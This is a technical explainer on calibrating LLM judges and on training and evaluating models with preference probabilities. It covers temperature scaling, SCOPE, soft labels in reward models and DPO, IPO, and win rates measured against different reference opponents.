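This kind of error affects any use that depends on the size of the probability. If a developer accepts every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.90 and the judge is overconfident, far more than 10% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong. Soft win rates will be too extreme, as will probabilities used as training labels or rewards. The error doesn't affect choosing a winner or sending the least certain 10% of pairs to a person.

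Overconfidence also distorts averages over several judges. Suppose that two well-calibrated judges give R1 a probability of 0.40, and a third gives it 0.99 when only 0.65 is justified. The average is 0.60, so R1 wins. If the third judge had given 0.65, the average would be 0.48 and R2 would win.

### Which probabilities are better calibrated

In Landesberg's test on 490 pairs, the judge stated the probability that response A was better, and a separate method read the probabilities of the tokens A and B. Landesberg sorted each set of probabilities into five bins and compared the average probability in each bin with how often A was better according to the reference standard.

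| Bin | Stated: average | Stated: A better | Token: average | Token: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean gap was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. The token probabilities were mostly below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37. Landesberg's average weights all five bins equally, so weighting them by the number of pairs, as in ECE, would probably increase the mean gap for token probabilities.

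The stated probabilities weren't good either. A was better less often when the judge gave a probability of 0.69 than when it gave 0.43. With only 490 pairs, some of that is probably noise, but probabilities in the middle of the scale clearly carried little information. Landesberg suggests that asking a model for a bare "A" or "B" makes it commit to an answer, while asking for a probability makes it account for its uncertainty. The test doesn't check this explanation.

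Other comparisons of token and stated probabilities have produced different results. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal is better can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same.

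In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with the share of ten repeated votes. Their data included about 10,000 pairs with human preferences. They also trained a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. The table gives the ECE for two of their judges on the human preferences.

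| Judge | Stated confidence | Share of ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |

Stated confidence was better for Llama, and voting was better for Qwen. The difference may come from the prompts, since the Llama judges named a winner while the Qwen judges scored both responses. The probe did well with both judges and used about a tenth as much computation as voting, but it requires labelled training data and access to the model's internals.

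Calibration also depends on the difficulty of the test. Llama 70B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.145 on JudgeBench and 0.045 on the easier RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the better result to the judges' higher accuracy on RewardBench. A judge that always reports near-certainty looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right. The probe, which gives more cautious estimates, did worse than stated confidence on RewardBench, with an ECE of 0.067 for the same judge.

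The most common error is overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the confidence of GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 was mostly between 90% and 100%, but their judgments were right much less often. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 39 and 47 percentage points, depending on how the researchers obtained its confidence.

### Correcting the probabilities

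If a judge's log-odds are simply too large, temperature scaling will fix them by dividing them by a constant. It replaces $\sigma(z_A-z_B)$ with $\sigma((z_A-z_B)/T)$, using the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled pairs. Setting $T=3$ would exactly undo the tripling in the earlier example. When Li and colleagues applied temperature scaling to Gemma-2-9B's token probabilities, the ECE fell from 0.129 to 0.083. The judge's agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%, because scaling can't move a probability across 0.5.

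Their main method was to train the judge to state better probabilities. For each pair in their test, they estimated the target share from ten votes by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took on randomly chosen personas. In the most successful version of the training, the judge saw pairs with a single vote each, stated a probability $p$ that B was better, and received the reward

$$R = 1-(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. If the true share for B is $q$, the expected reward is $1-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2$, which is highest at $p=q$. With a true share of 0.70, stating 0.70 earns 0.79 on average, and stating 1.00 earns 0.70. The judge does best by reporting the share honestly, even though it never sees more than one vote per pair.

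The table compares stated probabilities before and after this training.

| Judge | Mean squared error | ECE | Agreement with majority | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 0.126 | 0.118 | 78% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, before | 0.182 | 0.185 | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after | 0.089 | 0.102 | 86% | 90% |

Training improved both the verdicts and the probabilities, whereas temperature scaling can improve only the probabilities. However, temperature scaling gave Gemma a slightly lower ECE than training did (0.083 against 0.088). The remaining errors are also large. A mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28, and the noise from using only ten votes explains at most a third of the squared error.

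The voters were a language model playing personas, so these results show that a judge can learn the preferences of a simulated population. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three people. The trained Gemma agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Agreement with the majority tests winner labels, so it doesn't show how well the probabilities match the shares of real readers who prefer each response.

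A correction may also fail on a new task. Afrin and Shihab tested this across eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and code, with thirteen models judging whether single answers were correct. Platt scaling, which shifts the log-odds as well as stretching them, had a harm rate of 34% when fitted on one task and applied to another. Temperature scaling with just 16 labelled examples from the new task had a harm rate of 9%. The same problem probably affects pairwise judges, given how much their calibration varies between RewardBench and JudgeBench. A small labelled sample from the intended task is therefore likely to be more useful than a large one from a different task.

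### Accepting only the safer verdicts

A developer who only wants to know which verdicts to trust can do without calibrated probabilities. Badshah and colleagues start from the average $\bar p$ over both orders and measure uncertainty by its entropy,

$$s = -\bar p\log\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p),$$

which is highest at 0.5 and falls towards 0 as $\bar p$ approaches 0 or 1. Their method, SCOPE, accepts a verdict if $s$ is below a threshold and otherwise abstains. To set the threshold, the developer chooses a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and collects pairs with human labels. SCOPE then takes the highest threshold at which

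$$\text{errors accepted} \le \alpha\times\text{verdicts accepted}-1.$$

With an error limit of 10%, SCOPE can accept 100 verdicts if at most nine are wrong. It allows nine errors instead of ten to leave a safety margin for the next, unseen pair. Only the order of the pairs by uncertainty matters, so tripling a judge's averaged log-odds would change the threshold but not which verdicts SCOPE accepts.

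Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using half to set the threshold and half to check it, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on 24.5% of pairs when it judged all of them. Accepting only verdicts with a token probability of at least 0.90 kept 81% of the pairs, but 18.4% of those verdicts were wrong, nearly twice the 10% maximum implied by that threshold. SCOPE with a 10% error limit kept 54% of the pairs, and 9.8% of those verdicts were wrong.

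The same experiments show why a low ECE isn't enough for deciding which verdicts to accept. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena. AUROC here is the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.073 | 0.472 |
| Token probability, one order | 0.138 | 0.735 |
| Token probability, average of both orders | 0.112 | 0.736 |

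Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but it separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. A judge that reported about 85% confidence every time and was right 80% of the time would produce much the same result.

SCOPE's guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts on average, not to any particular pair. It also assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones, so it does not cover legal drafting if the threshold was set on chat questions. Badshah and colleagues left out pairs that people had judged to be ties, which makes the benchmarks easier than ordinary use. Stricter error limits sharply reduce the share of verdicts that SCOPE accepts. With a 5% limit on MT-Bench, it accepted 7% of Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts and 2% of those from the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B.

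## Training on labels and on probabilities

Developers often collect comparisons first and train on them later. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and either a winner label or a preference probability. Developers can use these records to train a reward model or the policy, which is the model that writes the responses.

Most reward models still learn from winner labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the most common objective, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses it on preference data it describes as noisy and often labelled by language models. Newer methods don't always beat it. In *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) found that plain Bradley–Terry models predicted preferences better than judges trained to reason with GRPO.

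### The loss for a label and the loss for a probability

Let $d = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the scores that a reward model gives two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(d)$ and the second with probability $1-\sigma(d)=\sigma(-d)$. The reward model is trained to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probabilities of independent labels multiply, and taking the negative logarithm turns their product into a sum, which training minimizes. A pair that the first response won adds $-\log\sigma(d)$ to this sum, the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries.

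If the record holds a preference probability $p$ for the first response, each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

This is the cross-entropy between the recorded probability and the model's own. Setting $p=1$ gives back the loss for a winner label. The slope of the loss is

$$L'(d)=\sigma(d)-p,$$

so training widens the difference while the model's probability is below $p$ and narrows it when the model's probability is above $p$. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, which means

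$$d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Recorded probability | Best score difference |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | no limit |

The last row covers a pair with one winner label, or with several that all agree. The slope is then $\sigma(d)-1$, which is negative for every $d$, so a wider difference always lowers the loss. The gains shrink quickly, with a loss of 0.105 at a difference of 2.20, 0.010 at 4.60 and 0.00005 at 10. In the running example, a single label therefore has the same effect for R1 over R2 as for R2 over R3.

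Repeated labels remove the problem. If the first response wins $k$ of $n$ votes, the separate losses add up to

$$-k\log\sigma(d)-(n-k)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is $n$ times the soft loss with $p=k/n$. Training on 52 labels for R1 and 48 for R2 is therefore the same as training on a probability of 0.52 with a weight of 100. The information disappears only if someone replaces the votes with their majority.

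The votes can also come from different pairs. Suppose a dataset has a thousand pairs in which one answer is in verse, each with a single label, and the verse wins 520 of them. A reward model that can't distinguish these pairs will learn a reward difference of 0.08 in favour of the verse. A model large enough to memorise each pair can instead increase the reward difference in every pair in favour of the labelled winner. Developers try to prevent this by training for only a few passes over the data and penalising large rewards.

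### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. They began with the usual RLHF goal, which is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, where the KL divergence measures the distance and $\beta$ sets the strength. The best policy has a known form:

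$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels:

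$$d=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right].$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy to reduce the loss $-\log\sigma(d)$. The policy's own probabilities take the place of a separate reward model.

Small changes in token probabilities can greatly change the odds of writing one response instead of another. With $\beta=0.1$, a preference of 0.90 for R2 over R3 requires the odds of writing R2 instead of R3 to rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. If both responses have 100 tokens, this happens when each token of R2 becomes about 12% more likely and each token of R3 about 10% less likely.

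Each pair affects the update in proportion to $\sigma(-d)$, the probability that the policy's implied rewards assign to the wrong winner, so pairs the policy ranks wrongly count for more than pairs it ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. DPO, which includes it, matched or beat PPO-based training on summaries and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

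Zhang and Ranganath prove that a change in the policy can lower the DPO loss without raising the policy's win rate. They recommend saving several versions of the model during training and choosing among them by win rate.

### The overfitting objection and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that DPO overfits when the preferences in the data are near-certain. Suppose that 80% of readers prefer one response, but only three readers have compared the pair. There is about a 50% chance that all three choose the favourite, in which case the data show a preference of 100%. The best $d$ is then infinite, so the best policy never writes the losing response. This is true whatever the value of $\beta$, although $\beta$ is supposed to control how far the policy moves from the starting model.

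A separate reward model learns from the same loss, but in practice its rewards stay finite because developers regularise the model and don't fit the labels perfectly. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference policy during training on those rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

They trace the problem to the use of log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise a response's average log-odds of winning, minus the KL penalty. Raising a preference from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the average probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. For stored winner labels, this leads to the loss

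$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The loss falls until $h$ reaches $1/(2\tau)$ and rises if $h$ goes further. Take two responses that are equally likely at the start, one of which always wins. IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.51 when $\tau$ is 10. DPO gives it a probability of 1 in both cases.

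In a small experiment with three possible responses, the researchers compared each pair once, and one response won both of its comparisons. The policy trained with DPO always chose that response at every penalty strength they tried, while the policy trained with IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the penalty was strong. The researchers also point out that DPO drives a response's probability to zero when it has never won. This could happen often with language models, since most responses in a dataset appear only once or twice.

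With one label per pair, IPO sets the same target for the difference $h$ on every pair, $1/(2\tau)$, so it treats preferences of 0.52 and 0.90 alike. This stops $h$ from growing forever, but IPO can't recover the strength of a preference if it wasn't recorded. If the record includes the preference probability $p$, the best value of $h$ for that pair becomes $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$, which is twenty times larger for 0.90 than for 0.52.

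The method also depends on which responses the dataset includes. Suppose the starting model can write three responses and the dataset compares only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between those two, but the third can have any probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single solution only when the data cover the same responses as the starting model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of both DPO and IPO. A language model can write far more responses than any dataset can hold, so in ordinary use the data do not cover them all.

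### How AI feedback came to use probabilities

Anthropic's constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, used a language model to judge which of two responses was less harmful. The model read a conversation, a written principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. Anthropic used the model's probabilities for the two letters as soft labels to train a reward model, alongside human comparisons of helpfulness. Soft labels gave much better results than winner labels. Anthropic attributed this to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated.

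When the model reasoned before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, which Wang and colleagues later called sharpening. Training on these probabilities made the policy's responses more extreme, so Anthropic limited them. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and a range of 40% to 60% helped more, so Anthropic used the narrower range. A probability of 0.99 became 0.60, which reduced the target difference from 4.60 to 0.41. Since nearly all the original probabilities were extreme, nearly all the new ones must have been either 0.40 or 0.60. The limit therefore kept the reward differences small, but the new probabilities couldn't be used to tell which pairs were close.

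In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI labels could replace human ones altogether. Google's PaLM 2 Large judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two preference probabilities to offset position bias. They trained a reward model on these averages with the cross-entropy loss, then used it to train a policy much smaller than PaLM 2 Large. For comparison, they trained another policy the same way using human winner labels.

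People preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to those of a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. In dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and people showed no clear preference between the two policies when they compared them directly. The experiment shows that AI probabilities can be good training labels, but it doesn't show whether they work better than AI winner labels, because it included no policy trained on those.

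Another of their results suggests that training can work despite many wrong labels. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet the policy trained on the smallest model's labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly worse than the 71% for the policy trained on the largest model's labels. One likely reason is that unrelated errors on different pairs partly cancel out, though an error that the judge repeats, such as always preferring longer summaries, would not.

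### Soft labels in DPO

There are two obvious ways to use a probability in DPO. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses it as a target, by putting DPO's $d$ into the soft loss. Training stops moving a pair when the policy's implied preference equals $p$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduced a method, GDPO, that uses the probability mainly as a weight. If the first response is the favourite, its loss is

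$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,d\big).$$

The factor $2p-1$ is 0.80 for a preference of 0.90, 0.04 for 0.52 and 0 for an even split, so close pairs have little effect on the policy. But for any preference above 0.50, the loss still falls as $d$ grows, so GDPO slows the growth of $d$ without limiting it.

The researchers tested these methods with PaLM 2 models. They used the large model's token probabilities, averaged over both orders, as soft labels and rounded them to get the winner labels. In popular datasets most of these probabilities were above 0.95, so they created new pairs with closer preferences. One set, based on Plasma Plan, contains step-by-step plans for everyday activities such as seeing a film. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the large model preferred each policy's response to one of its own. The last column is for the plans dataset after removing training pairs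 with probabilities of 0.80 or higher.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plans | Plans, closer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 62.6 | 62.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| DPO, winner labels | 86.2 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| cDPO, probability as target | 83.3 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 68.6 |
| GDPO, probability as weight | 88.9 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| IPO, winner labels | 91.1 | 80.4 | 56.2 | 47.6 |
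| IPO, probability as target | 90.2 | 81.9 | 55.2 | 52.4 |

Using the probability as a target made DPO worse in all four columns, with the largest drop on the closer pairs, while using it as a weight improved DPO by about 2 or 3 points in all four. IPO's theoretical advantage over DPO doesn't carry over to every task. IPO did best on helpfulness and did well on harmlessness, but it barely improved on the starting model for plans.

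The poor results for cDPO are surprising because it was the best of the three DPO methods at predicting preferences. DPO predicted 94% of the labels correctly for pairs like those in its training data, but only 62% to 66% when the pairs included responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The researchers explain that predicting preferences and writing well are different goals. In the tests, each policy always wrote its most probable next token. A policy can reproduce the preference probabilities accurately and still have a mediocre response as its most probable one, if the starting data had many mediocre responses. cDPO may also have changed the policy too little, since a soft target stops training earlier. A smaller $\beta$ would allow a larger change.

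Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about soft labels. The same large model supplied the labels, the opposing responses and the final verdicts, so a policy could score well by learning that model's quirks. The winner labels used for DPO also lacked the random errors that soft labels should reduce. Rounding a probability of 0.60 always selects the response the judge prefers, whereas a single human vote would select the other response 40% of the time.

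### When probabilities make better labels

An accurate probability can replace many votes. If 60% of readers prefer one response in a pair, the share of $n$ votes that response receives has a typical error of $\sqrt{0.24/n}$. A judge whose probability was usually within 0.05 of the true value would provide about as much information about that pair as the votes of 100 readers.

Existing judges are much less accurate. The best one tested by Li and colleagues had a typical error of 0.28, about the same as that of an estimate from three votes. Its errors may also be similar on similar pairs, in which case adding more pairs wouldn't average them out.

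The harm from a wrong probability depends on how extreme it is, so soft labels reduce the damage from a small bias on a close pair. Suppose readers prefer the shorter of two answers with probability 0.52, but a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer one. The judge's probability for the shorter answer falls to 0.40. A winner label records this as a win for the longer answer, and training on it pushes the score difference in that answer's favor without limit. A soft label sets a target score difference of only 0.42 in the wrong direction.

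Training on probabilities offers little protection from a judge that is confidently wrong. For example, Landesberg's token probabilities of about 0.98 were right only 61% of the time, so a reward model trained on them would be pushed toward a reward difference of 3.9 between the two responses, when 0.45 would be right. The error is easier to correct if the judge's log-odds are all too large by the same factor. The rewards then keep their order and grow by that factor, which a developer can offset with a stronger KL penalty.

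The correct target probability also depends on why the labels disagree. If 90% of readers prefer R2 to R3, the target should be 0.90. If all readers prefer R2 but 10% of the labels are clerical mistakes, R2 still gets 90% of the votes, but the target should be 1. Researchers have developed losses for the second case that allow for flipped labels, such as robust DPO, which *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes. The vote count is the same in both cases, so the developer has to know how the labels arose.

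A dataset needs several votes per pair to capture real disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) derives soft labels from such votes in four public datasets with about 8,000 to 40,000 pairs each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on vote shares to reproduce disagreement instead of treating it as noise. It therefore measures success by the squared error of the probabilities instead of by accuracy.

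With a fixed number of votes, a developer has to choose between more votes per pair and more pairs. Li and colleagues compared the two for training judges that state probabilities, using 50,000 pairs with one vote each and 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. They used reinforcement learning on the single votes and supervised training on the share of the ten votes each response received. For reinforcement learning, they tested both the squared-error reward described earlier and a logarithmic reward that corresponds to the cross-entropy loss.

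| Training data and method | Gemma-2-9B: squared error | Gemma-2-9B: agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B: squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 single votes, squared-error reward | 0.076 | 87% | 0.089 | 86% |
| 50,000 single votes, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 85% | 0.119 | 82% |
| 5,000 shares of ten votes, supervised | 0.097 | 83% | 0.114 | 83% |

Li and colleagues conclude that many single votes use the budget better because they cover more varied prompts. That is plausible, but both the training methods and the data differed. With the logarithmic reward, training on single votes worked only slightly better than training on shares for Gemma and slightly worse for Qwen, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much as how the votes were spread.

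## The win rate and what it is measured against

A win rate can be interpreted only if the opponents are known, because a rate of 0.90 can mean that a response is excellent or that its opponents are poor. In the running example, R2 wins 48% of the time against R1 and 90% against R4. The choice of opponent can also change the order of two responses. Against R4, R3 scores 0.60 and R1 scores 0.52, so R3 looks better, although the judge slightly prefers R1 when it compares the two directly. Against R1, the other three responses all score 0.48, so these win rates cannot be used to rank them.

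### Choosing the opponents

The simplest opponent is one reference response, which developers store with the prompt and reuse. The win rate is then a single preference probability or winner label. Because the opponent stays the same, a rise from 0.40 to 0.70 shows that the model has improved by the judge's standard. But two responses that beat the reference get the same label, even if one is much better than the other. A response can also do well only because the reference has an unusual flaw.

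Averaging a response's win rate over many outputs of a reference model, often a frozen copy of the model from before training, makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one output. The average shows how the response compares with what the reference model usually writes. It stops being useful once nearly every response wins, since a policy that already wins 98% of the time can gain only two more percentage points.

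The average shows progress only if the reference model stays fixed. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which takes its reference from the model in training. The reference then improves along with the responses, so the average may stay flat. One version of their own method uses responses from a fixed model instead. In most of their tests, this version did at least as well as counting wins within the group.

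Comparing a group's responses with each other shows which of the model's current attempts are better than the rest. The average win rate is always one half, so it can't show whether the group as a whole is good, bad or improving.

A flat average doesn't stop the model from learning, because individual responses still get different rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that, in a group of four, GRPO gives these win rates 4/3 of the weight they would have if the opponents were fixed. But developers need another measure, such as a win rate against a fixed model, to know whether training is working.

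A response's win rate within a group also depends on the other responses the model writes. R3 has a soft win rate of 0.39 in the group of four, but it would have 0.60 in a group of just R3 and R4, and 0.10 in a group of just R3 and R2.

### Why a middling reference works best

Developers often use a very strong model as the reference, but this wastes many comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as references on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of difficult user questions and creative-writing tasks. Five language models judged every pairing of the 22 models, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers then checked how well the win rates against each reference model reproduced the ranking from all the comparisons.

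With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a model from the middle of the ranking. The ranking it produced had a Kendall correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, so about 98% of model pairs were in the same order. The worst reference was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the test, with a correlation of 0.82, or about 91% of pairs. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts couldn't be used to tell the other models apart. Very weak references had the opposite problem, with prompts on which every other model won.

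The choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst reference to the best raised the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When judges compared every pair of models, the best judge's correlation was 0.18 higher than the worst's.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a reference whose strength is in the middle of the range of the models under test, unless there is a natural comparison, such as an existing method that a new one is meant to improve on. By the same reasoning, developers should replace a training reference once the policy beats it nearly every time. Win rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

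### Hard and soft win rates

The table repeats the preference probabilities from the running example and adds each response's win rate against the other three.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Hard win rate | Soft win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | – | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 |
| R2 | 0.48 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| R3 | 0.48 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| R4 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0 | 0.33 |

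R2's soft win rate, for example, is (0.48 + 0.90 + 0.90)/3 = 0.76. Its hard win rate is 2/3, because it is the favourite in two of its three pairs. R1 comes first by hard win rate and R2 by soft win rate.

These hard win rates are correct only if every label matches the judge's true favourite, as the majority of a very large number of votes would. With one vote per pair, R1 would win all three comparisons only 14% of the time, and its average hard win rate over many such rounds would be 0.52, the same as its soft win rate. The number of votes behind each label therefore affects what a hard win rate measures.

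Hard win rates are also more sensitive to small errors. If the judge's preference for R1 over R2 were 0.48 instead of 0.52, R1's hard win rate would fall from 1 to 0.67 and R2's would rise from 0.67 to 1. Their soft win rates would change by only about 0.01.

### The Copeland and Borda rules

Voting theory has names for both measures. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) defines an option's Copeland score as the number of opponents it beats with probability above 0.5. Dividing this score by the number of opponents gives the hard win rate. An option's Borda score is the sum of its preference probabilities, and dividing it by the number of opponents gives the soft win rate. On each ballot in an election, the Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower.

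The Copeland rule favors options that win a majority against as many rivals as possible, regardless of the size of each majority. An option that beats every other, as R1 does, is called a Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule always selects it. The Borda rule favors broadly acceptable options, so a large margin over one rival can make up for a narrow loss to another.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Copeland winner. But red gets 7 Borda points, blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so red is the Borda winner.

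Red wins under the Borda rule only because green is an option. Without green, blue would beat red three points to two. Everyone ranks green immediately below red, so green is in effect a slightly worse copy of red. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to similar options, or clones, among the Borda rule's weaknesses. In a group of sampled responses, a weaker near-copy of a response can raise that response's soft win rate in the same way.

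The right rule depends on the purpose. If the only choice is between R1 and R2, slightly more readers will prefer R1. If the realistic alternatives are answers like R3 and R4, R2 is safer because 90% of readers prefer it to either.

The Copeland and Borda rules can often produce different winners. Zoghi and colleagues used simulated clicks to compare 136 simple ways of ranking web pages, then drew random subsets of the 136. The Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of the subsets. The figure may be different for written responses.

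Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss in effect follow the Borda rule, according to a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that *Jackpot!* cites. The reason is simplest to see when the data include every pair equally often. The slope of the loss for one pair is the model's probability minus the recorded one. At the best fit, the slopes for all of a response's pairs add up to zero, so

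$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}.$$

The fitted strengths therefore reproduce each response's soft win rate exactly, even if the individual probabilities they predict are wrong. A stronger response always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by strength gives the same order as ranking them by soft win rate. That is why the best-fitting strengths in the running example put R2 above R1.

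### The argument that win rate is the only sound measure

Zhang and Ranganath argue that some form of win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a model from preference data alone. They start from two requirements, which they call preference-consistency and prevalence-consistency.

For one prompt, one response and one opponent, preference-consistency requires the score to equal $h(p)$, where $p$ is the preference probability and $h$ is some strictly increasing function. Prevalence-consistency requires a model that mixes answers to score the average of their scores, weighted by how often it gives each one. If a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, its score must be 70% of A's score plus 30% of B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

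Every evaluation is a mixture of these simple cases, so the score has to be an average of $h(p)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response and $y_0$ is an opponent's response. If $h(p)=p$, this is the ordinary soft win rate. Other functions give some differences in $p$ more weight than others. Log-odds, for example, give more weight to differences near 0 and 1.

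The proof doesn't determine which $h$, which opponents or whose preferences to use. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of $h$ and opponents doesn't affect which policy is best. It does in the running example, where R2 does best against an even mix of the four responses, but no response does better against R1 than R1 itself.

The requirements also exclude some reasonable goals. A developer might want to reject any model that gives a terrible answer to more than one prompt in a thousand. That rule isn't an average, so it violates prevalence-consistency.

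#### What follows for RLHF and DPO

Zhang and Ranganath classify training methods by whether they directly maximise a win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF maximises a win rate with log-odds as $h$, minus a KL penalty. Any change that improves the RLHF objective therefore raises this win rate, brings the policy closer to its starting model, or does both.

DPO targets the same best policy, but its loss can fall without the win rate rising, partly because the stored pairs may not resemble the policy's current responses. Training can improve the policy's ranking of a stored pair while making some other, worse response more likely. Collecting fresh pairs doesn't fully solve this, because the DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts the labels, not how often its responses win.

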